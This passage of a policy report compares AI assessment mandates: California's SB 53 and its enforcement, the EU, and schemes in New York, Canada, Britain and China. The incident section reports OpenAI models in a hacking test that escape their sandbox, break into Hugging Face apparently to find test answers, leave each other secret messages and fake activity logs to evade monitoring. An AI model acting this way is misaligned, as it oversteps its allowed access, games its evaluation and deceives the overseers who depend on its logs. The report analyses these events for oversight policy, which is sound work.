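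These counts depend on fine judgements about wording. Zhu used Claude models for much of the coding and to check its consistency, and no second person coded the documents independently. The models' codes agreed well on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, but less well on whether the company had properly announced the change. The finding that most changes weakened commitments is therefore more reliable than the exact share of changes that companies left unexplained.

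### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under the law came five weeks after it took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it said was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards the framework required at that level. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

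*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's defence. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the model's safety report. Its tests and its own experts had found no such autonomy, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led public rankings for working autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release.

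OpenAI may have intended this reading all along, but it could have avoided the dispute by amending its framework first, which the law allows if the company publishes a justification. A promise is hard to rely on when the company explains what it means only once it becomes inconvenient. Before the law took effect, Stelling and colleagues had pointed out that it was unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework, and this case didn't settle the question. The attorney general's office, the only body that can bring a case under the law, said it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

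Before 2026, a dispute like this could only have embarrassed OpenAI, but now a court might have to decide what the framework means.

### An incident that nobody had to report

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 tested the rules on incidents. OpenAI had switched off its models' safety filters to measure how well they could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the only service linking their test environment to the outside. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the test answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI realized that its models were responsible.

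At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, Mission Local writes. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
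- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic, so only the law's provision on deception might apply. Investigators found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to evade monitoring. But the law excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED reads this as covering OpenAI's test. A court could read the exclusion more narrowly, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not whether its models would deceive OpenAI. Even then, the state would have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

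The definition therefore works badly as an early warning. Most reportable events require somebody to have been hurt already, whereas reports of near misses could alert officials to a danger while there is still time to act. The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face noticed it and OpenAI then chose to disclose its part. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed incidents of their own, which the law didn't cover either. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

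State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

### California's lawsuit and the EU's first requests

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Bonta sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026).

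The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed weeks of warning signs and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

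The complaint's heading cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 allows only fines, while Bonta also wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change how it works. The most serious enforcement action against a frontier developer so far rests at least partly on older, general laws, and Bonta could probably have brought much of the case without SB 53. SB 53 may still help the case if OpenAI's published framework serves as evidence of what the company had promised.

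EU enforcement seems to have gone no further than the formal requests for information that the AI Office began sending in August. Developers don't yet know how the Commission will judge a poor risk assessment or how large a fine it would impose.

### How much the laws explain

Lawmakers wrote these duties to resemble what the leading developers were already doing. The preamble to SB 53 describes published frameworks as an existing industry best practice, and CSIS finds that the bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while stricter ones failed. CSIS also says laws and company policies evolved together, with many of the same companies, researchers and campaigners involved in both. A company that complied with SB 53 on its first day may have done so without changing its practices.

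Despite the similarity, the law may also have kept some developers from dropping their frameworks under competitive pressure, since doing so is now illegal. Outsiders can't tell, because the number of published frameworks would have stayed at twelve whether or not the law prevented any withdrawals.

California's influence is even harder to separate from the EU's, because most large developers faced both sets of duties within five months and could use much of the same material for both. The incidents of 2026 also gave companies other reasons to change. A company that improved its containment in August could have been responding to the AI Office's new powers, to the attack on Hugging Face or to its own staff. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. OpenAI's two pauses that year followed problems with its own models, and SB 53 required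 neither.

The clearest sign of legal influence is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. Zhu found that its promise to explain material changes within 30 days follows the Californian text almost word for word. Anthropic also added a list of changes, which the law doesn't require, but readers can't check it because Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions. The matching wording shows that the law changed what Anthropic wrote. It would take different evidence, such as a developer delaying a release because its framework required it, to show that the law changed how carefully anyone tests a model.

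The state's first yearly summaries of incident reports and employee warnings are due by 1 January 2027, as are its recommendations on whether to update the definitions of covered models and developers. Officials must anonymise and combine the information in the summaries, which will make it hard to link a warning to what a particular company did next.

Singer and colleagues defend the law as a way to generate such evidence. Under its approach, which they call "trust but verify", companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. So far California has relied much more on trust than on verification, because SB 53 gives no public body a right to test a model. Singer and colleagues themselves say the state needs to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it learns about serious incidents.

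### Proposals for independent testing

Massachusetts could go further within weeks. In July 2026 its Senate added frontier AI rules to a $575 million economic development package. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the rules would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks from their models every four months. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) describes the proposal as an attempt to set the strictest state safeguards in the country.

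A fixed interval would suit models that change after release or that a company uses internally for months, if the final text covers such models. Four months would also give evaluators more time than the few days they often get before a launch. Developers could no longer refuse outside testing, but they would still choose and pay the evaluators. The evaluators would therefore have a commercial reason not to upset developers, and the state would need rules to keep them independent, much as it does for financial auditors.

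Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the House passed its version of the package by 148 votes to 2, without any frontier AI rules. Negotiators from both chambers have been trying to agree on a single text since 30 July but had not finished by 3 December. One senior negotiator was optimistic, while another warned that legislators might not complete all 12 bills at that stage. The bill lapses if both chambers don't pass an agreed text by 5 January 2027. The negotiators could also agree on the package but drop the AI rules.

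Mendelsohn's title seems to conflict with CSIS's description of Illinois as already requiring outside evaluation. The two laws may require different things, because an outsider can check a company's compliance with its framework without testing the model.

Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that a new bill, the Assure Act, would require these outside auditors and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. Dropping the audit requirement helped SB 53 become law in 2025, but the attack on Hugging Face may have changed what legislators will accept.

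The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bill in Congress that proposes independent testing. A federal law could spare developers from following several sets of state rules, but it might also replace strict state rules with weaker ones. The Trump administration has asked Congress for a light national framework that would override state AI laws, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. The FRONTIER Act has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

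## What happened under other compulsory AI assessments

California's frontier law has been in force for less than a year, and the European Commission could not fine a frontier developer until August 2026. Other mandates have a longer record. Canada has required federal bodies to assess automated decisions since 2020. New York City has required audits of hiring tools since 2023, and China began checking public chatbots the same year. Britain made its public records of government algorithms compulsory in 2024. These four mandates differ in who checks compliance and in what happens to those who don't comply.

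### New York's audits of hiring tools

If a New York employer uses Finch, Rowan's recruitment tool, to rank applicants, Local Law 144 requires the employer to hire an independent auditor every year to compare how often Finch selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

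The law sets no limit on bias. If Finch shortlists women at 85% of the men's rate, the employer publishes an "impact ratio" of 0.85. It could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using Finch without breaking this law. But American discrimination law has a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation, so a bad audit could help a rejected applicant sue.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these documents in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit. Most of the employers sampled hire Cornell University graduates, so the rate could differ for warehouses or restaurants.

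The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. An employer that treats Finch's score as the main factor would need an audit, but one that gives the score and an interview equal weight would not. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives the score.

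Researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because an employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might be hiding a bad result. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, so the law changed what at least one company did.

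The published results probably make the tools on the market look better than they are. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. That can be rational, since a discrimination case could cost much more than the maximum fine, which *Null Compliance* puts at $547,500 a year.

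New York City's consumer and worker protection department relies on complaints to find violations. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department also hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including asking employers to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

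Those 32 reviews covered only employers that had posted an audit. An employer that posted nothing could expect scrutiny only if somebody complained and the complaint reached the regulator, so a company worried about its results was safer not posting them.

### Canada's impact assessments

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that federal bodies use to make administrative decisions about people, or assessments that inform those decisions. Before using such a system, the body must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The senior official in charge of the programme that will use the system is normally responsible for this, and may also be the person who most wants to launch it.

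In November 2025 the government published a register of its AI systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, counted 409 systems at 42 federal bodies and found that 86% were for internal use. It is tempting to divide the number of published assessments by 409 to get a compliance rate, but the result would mean little. Many of the 409 may not need an assessment, because a program that summarises meetings, for example, decides nothing about anybody. The register also includes projects at an early stage, while the directive covers only systems in use. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists further exclusions:

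- the Canada Revenue Agency
- the armed forces
- systems from before April 2020, unless somebody has significantly modified them since

Some systems that need an assessment may also be missing from the register. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials assembled this early version from existing sources, including the impact assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. A system could therefore be missing from both lists if its department skipped the assessment and nobody had asked about it. This makes the register a poor independent check on the directive.

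The government could fix much of this by adding two columns to the register, one for whether the directive applies to a system and one linking to its assessment. The fields that Das and colleagues describe include each system's purpose, users, status, data sources and supplier, but not these two. They argue more broadly that the register presents AI as reliable tooling and leaves out how much judgement, training and uncertainty its use involves, so readers learn that a system exists but not how to contest it.

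Nearly half of Canada's published assessments concern the immigration department, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. That share alone doesn't show whether the department automates more decisions than others or complies better with the Directive on Automated Decision Making. IT departments ran many of the early assessments, and quality improved when lawyers and subject specialists took part. GCcollab's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation document, lists peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges. An assessment published after a system launches comes too late for anyone who wanted to object.

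### Britain's records before and after the mandate

The British government introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021 as a voluntary template in which public bodies explain what an algorithmic tool does, how it works and how it affects decisions. In February 2024 ministers announced that central government would have to use it, and the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out the details that December. Because the standard has been both voluntary and compulsory, it allows a before-and-after comparison that isn't possible for frontier AI.

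*Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in government, 2025) reported 59 published records in May 2025. Of these, 53 had appeared in the previous 12 months, which leaves about six from the two and a half years before. *Designing transparency for government AI* reported 125 records by April 2026.

| Period | Status | New records | Average per month |
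|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 to May 2024 | Voluntary until February 2024 | About 6 | 0.2 |
| May 2024 to May 2025 | Compulsory for central government | 53 | 4.4 |
| May 2025 to April 2026 | Compulsory for central government | 66 | 6 |

Government departments were also adopting more AI over these years, which probably explains some of the growth but can hardly explain a twentyfold rise in a single year.

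The announcement alone didn't produce the records, though. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting doesn't make teams send in their records at once, so her team drew up a plan for working with departments. The government then promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March that year. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the government kept this promise. Officials had a list of tools, a deadline and the backing of ministers, but they couldn't issue fines because the mandate is government policy, not a statute.

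The list left out tools that departments hadn't identified. The promise also didn't extend to the public bodies attached to departments, even though the mandate covers the ones that deal directly with the public. Local councils and the rest of the public sector can still choose whether to publish, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*.

Describing a tool in a record also doesn't prove that anyone tested it well. In March 2026 the government evaluated how much the records increase public understanding and trust, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. Whether departments now choose or build better tools is a separate question that is harder to answer by counting records.

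### China's test before launch

A Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must assess the chatbot's safety and file it with the internet regulator if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that the company files the generative AI service with the regulator's provincial office and files its algorithm separately with the national one. An app that only calls a model already on file needs a simpler local registration.

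Unlike the EU and California, China puts numbers on what counts as a pass. They come from the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025 and was based on a technical document from February 2024. These are its main thresholds:

| What the testers check | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions meant to provoke harmful output | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
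| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

An acceptable answer avoids 31 listed risks, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, obscenity, discrimination, breach of copyright and invasion of privacy. The limit on refusals stops a company from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. The subjects it should answer questions about include China's political system, history and beliefs.

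These thresholds may be tolerable for insults, but they would be far too loose for the most severe harms, such as those from weapons. A model could answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions and still pass the Chinese test. By comparison, when Wren refused all 300 requests for help with a nerve agent, Alder could conclude only that the failure rate was probably below 1%. The 31 risks do not explicitly include biological weapons, hacking or loss of control, although a general entry for content that other laws prohibit might cover some requests for dangerous instructions.

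The test bank must contain at least 2,000 questions and change every month, which makes it harder to train a model to pass a fixed test. But the standard also suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve their models. If a company draws its test from the same questions, the score will make the model look safer than it is.

The number of services on file grew from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, 2025), and to 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 there were 1,245, plus 955 apps with the simpler registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that officials in Beijing had cut the average filing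 time to two months by February 2026.

Those totals include only the services that got through, not those the regulator turned away or those launched without filing. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that the first phase of a national campaign dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking AI products. The figure covers violations in general, so it can't be used to work out what share of services went unfiled, but it suggests that policing is still needed after a pre-launch check. CSET, the American research centre that translated the standard, doubts how far officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so often.

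### Why the results differ

| Mandate | Who must comply | Who checks | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Employers | City department, mainly after complaints | 18 of 391 employers had published an audit; nobody knows how many needed one |
| Canada | Federal bodies | Mainly the official in charge of the programme | 409 systems on the register; the number that needed an assessment is unclear |
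| Britain | Central government | A central team working from departments' lists | About 6 records before the mandate, 59 a year later, 125 by April 2026 |
| China | Companies offering generative AI to the public | Internet regulator, before launch | 1,245 services on file; refusals and unfiled services unknown |

China's filing requirement gives companies the strongest reason to comply, because a company without a filing cannot lawfully reach the public. In the incentive formula, the loss of a market matters more here than the fine. Apps must also display the name and filing number of the model they use, so a user or an inspector can notice when the number is missing.

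Britain's register got results with much weaker powers, and its list of known tools probably mattered as much as the mandate. A central team could see that a department had declared ten tools but published four records, and ask about the other six. New York has no central collection of audits and no list of employers that need an audit, so nobody could have made the same check there, even with more staff.

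The four mandates differ in many ways besides enforcement. Chinese companies have strong reasons besides AI to please their regulator, and British departments take instructions from ministers. The British before-and-after comparison is therefore better evidence of a mandate's effect than any ranking of the four.

### What carries over to frontier developers

New York's scope problem already exists in frontier AI regulation. Outsiders can't tell whether Mistral or DeepSeek is breaking California's law by not publishing a framework. The EU's high-risk duties, which don't yet apply, will have a similar weakness, because providers decide whether their own product counts as high-risk. The EU's rules for frontier models are better in this respect, because a provider must notify the Commission when its model crosses the compute threshold, which gives officials at least a partial list of the models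 covered.

The comptroller's findings raise a concern about staffing at the AI Office. New York's audits are mostly tables of selection rates, yet the city missed at least 16 of 17 potential problems. The AI Office has few people to review safety frameworks and model reports, which are much harder to judge.

Publishing bad results carries a similar legal risk. If Alder reports that its model nearly reached a dangerous threshold, a court may later treat the report as proof that Alder knew of the danger.

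Other parts of the record apply poorly to Alder. Most New York employers rent their hiring tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's model or training data. Alder can see both for its own model, so it has less excuse for a thin assessment. British departments answer to ministers and don't risk losing customers to a rival while they complete their records, so the twentyfold rise in those records doesn't mean that a company competing with others would delay a launch.

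China's experience also gives little reason to expect that one compulsory test will lead companies to run others. DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI all helped draft the Chinese standard. None of the three is known to have published a framework for severe risks, although MiniMax and 01.AI promised one when they joined the Seoul commitments.

The British method may be the easiest to copy, because there are few frontier developers. The AI Office could publish a list of the models that providers have notified, with the dates on which it received each framework and report, and keep the documents confidential. Outsiders would then know whether Mistral had failed to write a framework or had kept it private.
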